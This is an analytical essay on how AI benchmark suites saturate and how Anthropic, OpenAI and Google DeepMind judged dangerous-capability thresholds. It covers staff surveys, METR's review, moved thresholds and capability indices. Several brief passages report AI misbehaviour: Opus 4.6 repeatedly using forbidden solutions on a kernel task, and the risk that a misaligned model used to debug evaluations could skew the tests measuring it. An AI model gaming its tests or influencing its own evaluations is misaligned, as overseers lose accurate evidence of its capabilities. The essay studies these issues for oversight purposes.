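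One defence is to measure every model against a fixed reference point, such as the last model that the developer studied thoroughly and judged safe. This catches improvements that accumulate across models, but somebody still has to decide how much accumulated improvement is too much. A harder suite doesn't supply that limit either. The developer could set it using evidence that links scores to outcomes, such as trials in which people attempt dangerous-seeming work with help from models at several different scores. It would need to repeat those trials as models improve.

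### Benchmarks and gaps

Some forecasters have tried to estimate the distance beyond a full suite directly. In April 2025, a group now called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, together with a forecast of when a company would have a "superhuman coder". Such a system could do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and forecasters from the company FutureSearch prepared the forecast using two methods, one of which was called "benchmarks and gaps".

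The method starts from RE-Bench, a METR set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks that gives human experts about eight hours on each. METR's time-horizon suite includes some of its tasks. The forecasters first estimated when AI models would match the best human results on RE-Bench. They then asked what a model with such a score might still lack, and estimated the time needed to close each gap:

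- handling projects that take people much longer than eight hours
- working in very large codebases
- managing without ready-made tests and clear instructions
- running several connected projects at once
- learning the specialised skills of a leading AI company
- doing all this cheaply and quickly enough
- anything they had failed to list

Adding the gaps to the RE-Bench date gave a probability distribution for when the superhuman coder would arrive, and 2027 was among the most likely years in the model-based forecasts.

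The method accounts for censoring by using a full RE-Bench score as the starting point for the second estimate, rather than as evidence that the capability has arrived. However, the second estimate rests mostly on judgement. METR's trend gave some guidance on longer projects, but there was little or no data on how long a model takes to learn to work without ready-made tests.

In an example with invented numbers, the part estimated by judgment accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 months for the date of RE-Bench saturation and 24 months for the total for the gaps. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(4² + 24²), or 24.3 months. A perfect forecast of the saturation date would reduce that to 24 months, so fitting better curves to benchmark scores could improve this forecast by at most about 1%.

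The best-known criticism, published in June 2025 by a blogger who writes as titotal, concerned how the forecast extended time horizons. In a large share of its simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next ones take 3.6, 3.24 and so on, and the infinite series sums to 40 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting value. A target 8 doublings away takes about 23 months to reach and one 16 doublings away about 33, compared with 32 and 64 under steady doubling. The assumption makes the forecast date insensitive to the remaining distance, which is the quantity a gap estimate is supposed to supply.

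It is reasonable to expect some acceleration, because AI models may speed up the research that improves them, and because going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step for people than going from one-day to two-day projects, though both are doublings. Critics argue that the data available in 2025 were not enough to distinguish an accelerating curve from steady doubling, while the choice between them changed the forecast by years.

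The AI Futures Project later replaced the two separate methods with a single model, which extends METR's time horizons up to the level that full automation of coding would need. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of METR's tasks and human sample, quotes the project calling METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The new model doesn't need a separate figure for each gap, but someone still has to judge what horizon an automated coder needs, and that estimate has to account for all the gaps.

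### How wide the gap turned out to be

By late 2026 there was some evidence on the size of the gap between test results and performance on the job. OpenAI publishes estimates of how often its agents complete real research tasks inside the company without human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the estimated share rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

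Fitting a METR-style curve to these figures, with the middle of each band as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The best models had reached about 40 hours on METR's suite. A model that could reach the top of the range of METR's January suite still failed half of the two-hour jobs that OpenAI's researchers gave it.

Part of the difference comes from how people's time is counted. METR's contractors start with no more context than a new hire, and METR says its times probably overstate how long a professional would need for similar work in a familiar setting. Naam puts this effect at up to tenfold, but the ratio here is about eighteen. Much of the rest presumably comes from the tasks themselves, since real work has vaguer goals and no program to check the result. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations,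 and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index.

Naam concludes that the charts based on benchmarks are badly and increasingly misleading. He estimates the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and about 9 minutes for Google's. He finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The two-point fit also shows slow growth at 80%, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, although those figures are extrapolated a long way from tasks of two hours or more. At 50%, the same fit shows the horizon doubling about every five months, close to METR's pace. Both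 results can be right if models have become much better at long tasks but still fail a persistent share of short ones.

Persistent failures on short tasks may determine when models reach a threshold like Anthropic's AI R&D-4, the full automation of a junior researcher's work. A junior researcher who failed one in five 16-minute tasks would need constant supervision, even if they sometimes completed much longer projects.

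## What did developers do when their threshold suites filled up?

During 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models whose test results could no longer rule out a dangerous capability. None of the three treated those results alone as proof of the capability. They responded with staff surveys, human trials, comparisons between models and precautionary safeguards. Anthropic's system cards give the fullest record.

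| Claude model | Tests that still counted against the next threshold | What the decision rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | Most tests for AI R&D-4 and CBRN-4 | Test results, plus extra biological safeguards as a precaution |
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Virology protocol trial | Survey of 18 staff, impressions of long tasks, the trial |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Virology protocol trial | Survey of 16 staff, trials and probing by experts |
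| Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | Short computational biology tasks | Scores at or below those of Opus 4.6 |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Few, since it saturated many tests | An overall judgement of risk |

### Opus 4 and Opus 4.5

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). When it released Opus 4, it could still rule out that the model had reached the thresholds requiring ASL-4 safeguards, but not that it had reached the lower biological threshold, which concerns people with basic technical training. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards without deciding whether the model had crossed that lower threshold.

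Six months later, the tests for AI R&D-4 also began to lose their value. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on the suite of scaled-down research projects, where a score below 0.60 would have ruled the threshold out. Anthropic noted that the model had "just barely reached" its benchmark marks. That is fair, since nothing important changes between 0.596 and 0.604, but for the same reason a score of 0.596 would have been little more reassuring.

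The company therefore also asked 18 employees, some of the heaviest users of its coding tool, whether Opus 4.5 could fully automate an entry-level remote research or engineering job. None thought so. Anthropic expected that models would soon solve every well-defined short task that human experts can, while still failing at much longer projects and at working with other people. It said it might build longer tasks, but might also have to rely more on expert judgement in its evaluations.

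Anthropic also made less depend on whether a model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It already met the threshold's security requirement. The other requirement was a case about the risks of a model pursuing its own goals, which Anthropic calls a sabotage risk report, and it promised to write one for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. It could then comply with its policy without making "difficult calls about edge cases". For this threshold alone, a wrong judgment would no longer leave a required safeguard missing.

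### The tests that Anthropic retired

With Opus 4.6, Anthropic went further and said that its first suite of AI research tasks, which includes the kernel speed-up, the four-legged robot and the compiler, was "no longer useful" as rule-out evidence. The company said it was discontinuing the suite and would probably drop most of its automated tests of AI research ability. It had already omitted from its biology testing some evaluations that Opus 4.5 had saturated.

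The card still reflects the older approach in places. The company calls the first suite's tasks "load-bearing", but says elsewhere that automated evaluations play no part in the ASL-4 rule-out. The second statement matches how the company reached the decision.

Dropping a test that can't rule anything out saves work, but it also ends the series of scores. On some of these tasks, scores still had room to rise. Opus 4.6 was well short of the mark on the complex compiler tests, so later models' scores could have shown how fast that gap was closing. Forecasters need such a series even when the developer no longer needs the test to reach a verdict. Anthropic still ran the first suite for Sonnet 4.6, less than two weeks later, but not the suite of scaled-down research projects.

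Testing had also begun to depend on the model being tested. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems. It judged the risk small for this model but warned that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it. A new automated comparison of results also found grading failures and showed that Opus 4.6 had repeatedly used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel task. Anthropic thought these faults did not change its overall conclusions, because it ran every test 30 times and mostly reported the best score.

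Automated biology tests filled up at the same time. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the lower marks on all six short computational biology tasks, and it beat the expert baseline on a separate set of computational biology problems. Anthropic therefore turned to human experts to assess the model for CBRN-4. In one trial, 20 molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows, some with the model and some with only the internet. Those with the model scored about twice as high. Anthropic had preregistered that it would look for a significant difference and for at least some participants who fully succeeded, but the graders judged no plan both highly creative and likely to succeed. More than a dozen specialists then probed the model and found it useful for reading the literature and generating ideas, but unreliable at telling good ideas from bad ones.

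The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that if a model aces every test for a property, its developer must either presume that the model has the property or admit that its tests weren't good enough. Acing rule-out tests like Anthropic's doesn't justify presuming that a model has the property, but it does show that better tests are needed. Anthropic had more or less conceded that need when it said that it might need longer tasks.

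### Sixteen members of staff

The decision on AI R&D-4 rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6, given better scaffolding and tools, had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already replace one.

Some of those five had given other answers that didn't fit, such as that the model was unlikely to handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then gave the result as 0 of 16.

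Anthropic set no cutoff for this survey and said only that it would expect a model at the threshold to get many positive answers from staff across most or all parts of the company. For Opus 4.5, it had considered the threshold ruled out if a majority of respondents thought the model couldn't replace a junior researcher and a majority put the speed-up from using it below threefold. Five positive answers out of 16 would easily have met the first condition, and the median speed-up staff reported for Opus 4.6, a doubling of productivity, is consistent with the second.

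That rule shows that a majority view can establish little. If a quarter of a company's researchers believed a model could do a junior colleague's job, most readers would take that as strong evidence that it might be true.

The survey results for the two models, 0 of 18 and 0 of 16, can't show a trend. Anthropic chose heavy users for the first survey and deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure in the second, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. Even with identical samples, two zeros would be no better a measure of the pace of progress than two perfect scores on a test suite, because both models were at the end of the survey's scale.

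The staff's written comments were more useful. Staff wrote that the model had enough "raw power" for junior research and sometimes finished a week's work in under a day with some help, but that it lacked taste, revised its plans badly and lost track of large codebases. Anthropic also looked at how its staff used the model and found many real tasks that it had failed and that a junior researcher would have found straightforward. These failures are better evidence than the vote because they don't depend on how a question was worded.

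### METR's review of the evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Claude model automating research, in any field, was very low. METR, which measures time horizons, also reviewed the evidence and concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim (METR, 2026). It published two versions of its review in May, one of which accounted for corrections that Anthropic planned to make.

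The most serious problem with the survey was the answer scale. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest answer available to the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who saw a 45% chance would have ticked the same box as one who saw no chance at all. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced a unanimous "no", although a 40% chance is too high to rule the outcome out. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people write any percentage.

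METR also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately. In its 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them about 19% slower. METR was especially sceptical of guesses about what a model could do with better tools that didn't exist yet, which is what the survey asked for.

It rated three other faults as minor:

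- The survey's title and opening line told staff that it would help to decide whether ASL-4 applied. The key question stood in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, and they may have felt more pressure in a conversation than on a form. METR saw summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think that the pressure was strong.
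- Sixteen responses are few.

The second fault may deserve a higher rating than METR gave it, because people can misread a question in either direction. If one in five respondents would change their answer on reflection, whichever answer they gave first, then about two of the eleven people who said "unlikely" would have moved to "likely". Nobody asked them to reconsider. Following up only with people who said "likely" biases the result toward "unlikely".

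METR also found a counting error. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly said the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic had counted the reply as a negative, and it told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different." The accurate count was fifteen people who put the chance below 50% and one who gave no direct answer. METR treated this as a significant issue in its original review but dropped it from the updated one because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

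One answer matters in a sample this small. If none of 16 people says yes, up to 17% of all technical staff might still say yes, at 95% confidence. If one does, that upper bound rises to 26%.

METR's remaining objections were to Anthropic's argument that a model that can't fully automate AI research poses little risk from automated research. METR replied that a model could greatly speed up AI progress long before it reached that point, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the research direction. It also thought Anthropic needed to justify, preferably with data, its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

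Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6, on private information from Anthropic that included examples of the model's mistakes, and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the original report to rely on.

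Much of that outside evidence did not exist on the day of release. Months of public use can confirm that a release was safe, but that evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release. METR began its official review on March 6, a month after Opus 4.6 came out. By the time it published its review in May, Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that neither the risk report nor METR's review covered.

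Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review, which METR said it wanted to narrow to a right to request redactions in future. Anthropic requested no redactions. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the next report, published in August, but did not do so.

### The virology mark that moved

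For CBRN-4, the virology protocol trial was the test on which Opus 4.6 still had not reached the threshold. Fewer critical failures are more worrying in this trial, and Anthropic lowered its threshold from 4.5 failures out of 18 (25%) to 1.8 (10%).

| Model used | Days allowed | Average score | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |

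Opus 4.5 had come within about one failure of the old threshold. Anthropic said it changed the threshold because the new figure better represents the obstacles people meet when they try to carry out a complex laboratory protocol. Simple arithmetic supports this. If each of the 18 possible failures occurs independently 25% of the time, for an average of 4.5 failures, only about one protocol in 180 has none. At 10%, about one in seven has none. If a single critical failure is enough to ruin the attempt, a group averaging 4.5 failures almost never succeeds.

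That calculation treats every expert as identical. In a real group, some people are much better than others, so an average of 4.5 could include a few protocols with no critical failures, and a state programme needs only one. A mark based on the share of protocols without a critical failure would measure the danger more directly than an average.

The change also affects forecasts. The old mark requires 3 to 1 odds of avoiding failures and the new one requires 9 to 1, a difference of 1.1 logits. Performance rose by 0.66 logits in the six months between the releases of Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. A forecaster who extended that line in November 2025 would have expected the next models to reach the old mark in about three months and the new one in about thirteen. Changing the mark therefore delayed the expected crossing by about ten months, more than any plausible error in fitting the curve.

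The new mark is also closer to the end of the scale, so by the Rasch formula a trial needs about twice as many protocols to measure a group's position relative to it with the same precision.

The forecaster's line may be worthless anyway, because failures across the three trials fell as the time allowed increased: 8.4 with two days, 6.6 with three and 5.6 with four. Differences between the models may have contributed nothing to this decline. Each trial had a control group that worked without the model for the same length of time, so the gap between the two groups would be a better series to extrapolate than the failures themselves.

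The verdict on Opus 4.6 was the same under either threshold, but the case for the new threshold would have been stronger if Anthropic had adopted it before a model came close to the old one.

### Judging a model by an earlier one

Later in February, Anthropic used a simpler method for Sonnet 4.6. The model passed most of the rule-out marks for AI R&D-4, but Anthropic determined its safety level by comparing it with Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 scored at or below Opus 4.6 on the automated tests, so Anthropic released it with the same safeguards. The company judged that Sonnet 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4 and said the safeguards for that threshold were in place anyway.

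Anthropic did not write a full risk report for Sonnet 4.6 because, it said, the model did not extend the frontier. The promise it made in the Opus 4.5 card applied only to frontier models. The first version of the Opus 4.6 card left out the word "frontier", and the company put it back on February 10, a week before it released Sonnet 4.6.

A comparison like this needs only a reliable ranking of two models, not an expert baseline or a pass mark. A suite can provide that ranking until scores get close to its maximum. But any mistake in staff's judgement of the older model, Opus 4.6, carries over to their judgement of Sonnet 4.6.

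This approach fails for a model that surpasses all earlier ones, as Mythos Preview did in April with what Anthropic called a "striking leap" in benchmark scores. According to *Section 2*, a third party's summary of the card's safety evaluations, it was the first model that Anthropic assessed under version 3 of its policy, which puts less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic concluded that the model had probably crossed CB-1, the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. It still judged the risk of catastrophe low, but this required judgement calls because the model saturated many of the concrete tests. Anthropic also examined the pace of improvement on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

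With Opus 4.8, in May, Anthropic again relied on comparison, saying the model did not push the frontier beyond its most capable one. At about the same time, it rewrote the threshold for novel weapons, which had covered models that could significantly help threat actors, to cover those that can "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", meaning the skill of world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a revision in the policy and a clarification in the system card. "Revision" is the better word, since a model could help a weapons team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. Forecasters have to treat a threshold reworded this way as a new question, because dates estimated for the old wording don't carry over.

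In another comparison, Anthropic said in July that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model. It had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk.

Anthropic could not say the same of its September model, which it describes as advancing the frontier. It released the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to general users and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards. A developer that splits access like this has less need to prove that the underlying model lacks a capability, but it then depends on the safeguards working.

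### OpenAI's precautionary levels

OpenAI's framework has two levels for cyberattacks. A High model would remove bottlenecks that limit how widely people can carry out attacks, and a Critical model could, roughly, find and exploit flaws in many well-defended systems on its own. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on February 5, 2026. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out, so it applied the matching safeguards.

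Anthropic faced much the same evidence that week. Opus 4.6 had saturated Anthropic's cyber tests and shown abilities the company had expected only later. But Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold, so the company had no level to assign. It added faster detection of misuse and said it might block malicious traffic in real time and would invest in harder tests.

The two companies also handled the same kind of uncertainty differently. OpenAI changed a model's classification when it could no longer rule out a level. Anthropic, in the same position on AI R&D-4, looked for other evidence, kept the verdict "not crossed" and supplied the safeguards anyway. In practice users and attackers would have met similar protections, but OpenAI recorded a crossing in February 2026 and Anthropic recorded none.

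A precautionary date marks when a company's tests could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold. That date depends on how hard the tests were and how much the company had spent on them. The model may have reached the threshold months later, or not at all. A forecaster who treats the date as a true crossing may place the capability too early, and any interval measured from that date will then be wrong too.

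Reuters reported that OpenAI said on August 7 it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. On September 1, about seven months after the earlier classification, OpenAI named it the first model at that level in *Path to Astra*. Two days later, the company began releasing the model to selected customers.

The February date is precautionary, so a later model may have been the first to reach High, which would make the real interval between High and Critical shorter than seven months. If GPT-5.3-Codex was instead already some way past High, the crossing came earlier and the interval was longer. The September date looks firmer, because OpenAI went in under four weeks from saying that it could not rule Critical out to stating that the model had reached it. A forecaster in February would have had only the first date, and so could not have calculated an interval.

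### Google DeepMind's alerts

As an early warning, Google DeepMind can set an alert threshold below each of the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) in its framework. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company may examine it more closely to decide whether it has reached the CCL. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four areas of risk: weapons information, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. It also describes an exploratory approach to misaligned models.

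Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in early 2026, reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. An alert helps forecasting by giving a second dated point before the critical level, but it does this only once. Stronger successors will normally reach the alert threshold too, so all further evidence has to come from closer examination. If the suite is nearly full, the two thresholds are also close together near its top, which shortens the warning period.

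In April 2026, Google DeepMind updated an earlier post (Google DeepMind, 2025) to add Tracked Capability Levels for some areas. Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk becomes significant, before the model reaches a critical level. A tracked level is a threshold defined by a description of the risk, whereas an alert is a score on a test. The description should help when a suite fills up, because it can outlast the test that a company uses to check it.

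Google released Gemini 4 Argon with a safety report at the end of September. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the company says it can't rule out that the model, without safeguards, is "approaching" three capability levels. Two are the first critical levels for cyberattacks and for information about biological weapons. The third is a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's potential to undermine or evade human oversight.

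Google said it couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching some levels, which is weaker than OpenAI's statement that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached one. A model can approach a level for one release or for five, so Google's statement puts almost no limit on how early or late the crossing could come. Google did add safeguards in response, and published a new overall assessment of how far its own machine-learning research had been automated.

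Thezvi found the report frustrating because it often gave scores with no way to tell what they meant. He observed that all the leading companies are moving towards such overall assessments. He thinks their practical decisions have been reasonable so far, but that the method depends on a strong safety culture and that none of the companies will commit to anything in advance.

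## Can measurement be extended past the pass mark?

Once models score near the maximum on a benchmark suite, evaluators can write harder tasks, put many benchmarks on one scale, study how models solved the tasks they all get right, or run trials to measure how much a model helps people. All four give some information about capability above the suite's range, but they require very different amounts of resources.

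### Longer tasks

METR's suite no longer has enough long tasks to give a usable upper limit on the time horizons of the best models. In early 2026 a METR staff member estimated that having two skilled people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, on top of the cost of writing the tasks.

The cost of timing people grows as fast as the models' time horizons, because doubling the length of the tasks doubles the hours people must work. If horizons double every four months, a suite that stays equally far ahead of the models needs 256-hour tasks a year later. Timing each of 50 such tasks twice would take 25,600 hours and, at the same hourly rate, cost about $8 million. Hiring more people wouldn't shorten the wait much, since one person needs more than six working weeks to finish a single 256-hour task.

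Models may therefore outgrow a suite before its designers finish it. Suppose work on the 32-hour tasks begins when the best model has a 16-hour horizon and takes a year. By then the best model's horizon is 128 hours, and on METR's curve (with β at 1) it solves 80% of the tasks. The suite could still rank models for a while, but even at release, a 50% pass mark could not rule out dangerous capabilities in the best model. The METR staff member expected that by mid-2027, if progress continued at the same rate, no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier would rule out dangerous capabilities.

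Evaluators could save money by estimating human times instead of measuring them. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from the successes and failures of many models, then used METR's 170 original tasks to convert difficulty into minutes of human work. Difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplied human time by about 2.26. *BRIDGE* then estimated human times for benchmarks that nobody had timed precisely, and found that the horizon doubled about every six months. That is close to the seven months METR first reported, but the agreement is only partly independent because the conversion relies on METR's own times.

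The method fails at the top of the scale. Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench hacking puzzles that no model had solved, because a task with no successes has no reliable difficulty estimate. A suite needs tasks that no model can do to extend its range, and people still have to time those.

### Partial credit and unsolved problems

Evaluators learn more from a long task if they record how many steps a model completes as well as whether it finishes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, can do this with a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps.

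The table shows why the count is useful. It assumes, for simplicity, that all steps are equally hard and that the attack ends at the first failure.

| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

A pass-or-fail score would stay near zero until the model succeeded at about nine steps in ten, so a forecaster would have no trend to extrapolate. The step count, by contrast, more than doubles between the first two rows. In practice steps differ in difficulty, so a model may get stuck on one hard step for several releases and then pass many easier ones at once. The count also cannot exceed 32.

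Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, consider this range the best public proxy for the cyber abilities that developers describe in their thresholds, though not a direct estimate of how often real attacks would succeed. The test uses a fixed way into the network so that results are comparable, whereas a real attacker could choose among several. Anterola and colleagues base their proposed minimum cyber threshold on the range, partly because an outsider can verify whether a model ever completes the whole attack. They looked for an equivalent in biology, but no test was unsaturated, accepted by the wider field and broad enough to cover every stage from planning to release.

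Mathematicians have offered another way to raise the ceiling, which is to pose unsolved problems. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, has a section of them, and the First Proof project collects others. These problems need no human baseline, but each works only once, because a published solution may end up in the training data of later models. Testers can rank models by giving them all the same fresh batch at once, but the next batch will differ in difficulty, so results from successive batches don't form a trend. The method is also poorly suited to weapons, because writing and circulating a list of unsolved weapons problems would itself be dangerous.

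### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't depend on any one suite. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It treats a whole benchmark much as the Rasch model treats a single question, but gives each benchmark its own slope:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The paper puts GPT-4.5's capability at 2.09 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with *D* = 2 and α = 3, GPT-4.5 would score about 57% and GPT-5 about 88%.

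Models that took more than one benchmark link those benchmarks together. An old model and a new one may never have taken the same test, but a third model that took both of their tests connects them. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, under a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks. They then chose the values of *C*, *D* and α that fitted the scores best, without using dates.

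The capability of the best models nevertheless rose in nearly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The published index uses a different scale. On that scale, Epoch AI finds a rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points for models that don't reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the index now uses Bayesian statistics, which attach an uncertainty to each estimate. The 90% interval for OpenAI's o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, or less than three months of progress. METR's interval for the same model's time horizon covers about six months of progress.

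By extending the line, Ho and colleagues forecast a capability score of about 4.4 by October 2028. To interpret this, they related their scores to METR's time horizons and got a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The conversion is very sensitive to the score. Their formula turns 4.4 into about 1,900 hours of human work and 4.5 into about 2,800, and 17 weeks matches 2,800 hours only if a week has 168 hours. In 40-hour weeks, the two scores convert to about 48 and 70 weeks. The ends of the interval are also more than a year of progress apart.

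In the paper's test of this kind of extrapolation, a line fitted to the data available in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's results, probably because reasoning models arrived just then.

The index can keep rising only while some of its benchmarks still have room, so it needs a continuing supply of harder ones. The method measures new benchmarks worst because few models do well on them at first, and Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest. Their formula also assumes that a perfect solver scores 100%, though they acknowledge that faulty questions lower the maximum. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted the data about as well as their S-shaped curve. The data therefore leave the shape near the ceiling uncertain, and that shape determines how much extra capability a few more points imply.

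### Thresholds on the speed of progress

Some thresholds concern how fast AI is improving, and a general index suits these well because it needs no expert baseline. Developers worry that models could speed up the research that produces the next models. OpenAI's framework describes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's policy in force when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 describes progress at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI, where automated research is a plausible cause of much of the doubling. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

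Anterola and colleagues show that the first two can be equivalent. If the normal rate is *r* a year, a company that moves at twice that rate for a year gains an extra (2*r* − *r*) × 1 = *r*. At five times the normal rate for *m* months, it gains an extra (5*r* − *r*) × *m*/12, which is also *r* when *m* is 3. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common threshold of five times the normal rate for at least three months, measured on the ECI.

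Anterola and colleagues applied it to Mythos Preview using scores read off a chart in Anthropic's system card. Anthropic had built its own version of the index from a different selection of benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. Mythos Preview scored about 161. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, so the rate of improvement was about 43.6 points a year. For the normal rate, they used the rise from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.66, well under the limit of 5. Measured from Opus 4.6, released 61 days before Mythos Preview, the ratio is 3.29.

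Measurement error alone is unlikely to have changed this verdict. If each of the four scores is uncertain by 1.5 points, about as much as for o3 on Epoch's version, and the errors are independent, the ratio lies roughly between 2.2 and 3.2. The choice of baseline matters much more. Ho and colleagues found that progress across the industry sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, and almost all of Anterola and colleagues' baseline period falls after that date. If Anthropic's models had followed the industry's slower pace before then, a baseline from that period would raise the ratio to about 5.2, and Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold. A dispute over the baseline is plausible, since Anthropic's earlier policies used 2018 to 2024 as the reference period and OpenAI's uses 2024.

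Over those 134 days, Anthropic's models gained about 10 points more than they would have at the normal rate. The two companies' thresholds imply about 16 extra points. At the same pace, the models would have gained the rest in another 12 weeks.

The formula is also sensitive to release timing. A model that comes out exactly three months after its predecessor needs a gain of about 20 points to cross the threshold, but after 134 days it needs 30. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that a company could stay under the threshold by delaying a release, and they suggest outside audits in that case. The threshold also measures past progress, which the new model had no chance to speed up. And a jump might come from more computing power instead of automated research, although Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress calls for extra safety measures whatever its cause.

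An alarm based on the speed of progress can also go off when progress has not sped up. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress, and their method detected it within two to three months if all models sped up and the data were moderately noisy. In simulations without any change, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the method never misses a real change, an alarm raises that probability to only about 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, combined with other evidence.

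### Can a general index stand in for a dangerous ability?

A single index of general capability predicts scores on specific benchmarks fairly well. Among benchmarks with more than 25 results, it explained 71% of the variation in scores on average. It also explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. A large jump on the index is therefore a good reason to test a model again for particular dangers.

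But the unexplained 29% is large enough that the typical gap between a model's predicted and actual score is more than half as big as the typical difference between models. Some of these gaps follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while some of Google's models did the reverse. The paper treats this as weak evidence that companies train for different strengths. A company that trained a model heavily on hacking could substantially raise its ability to attack networks while barely moving the index. Similarly, removing virology papers from the training data could lower a model's ability in virology with little effect on the index.

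The 38 benchmarks in the original index included one hacking test, Cybench, and no virology test. Adding more hacking and virology tests would help only a little, because the method would still reduce all the results to one number. Ruling out a specific ability requires evidence about that ability. Anterola and colleagues use the index only for AI research, the one area where the threshold itself concerns general progress.

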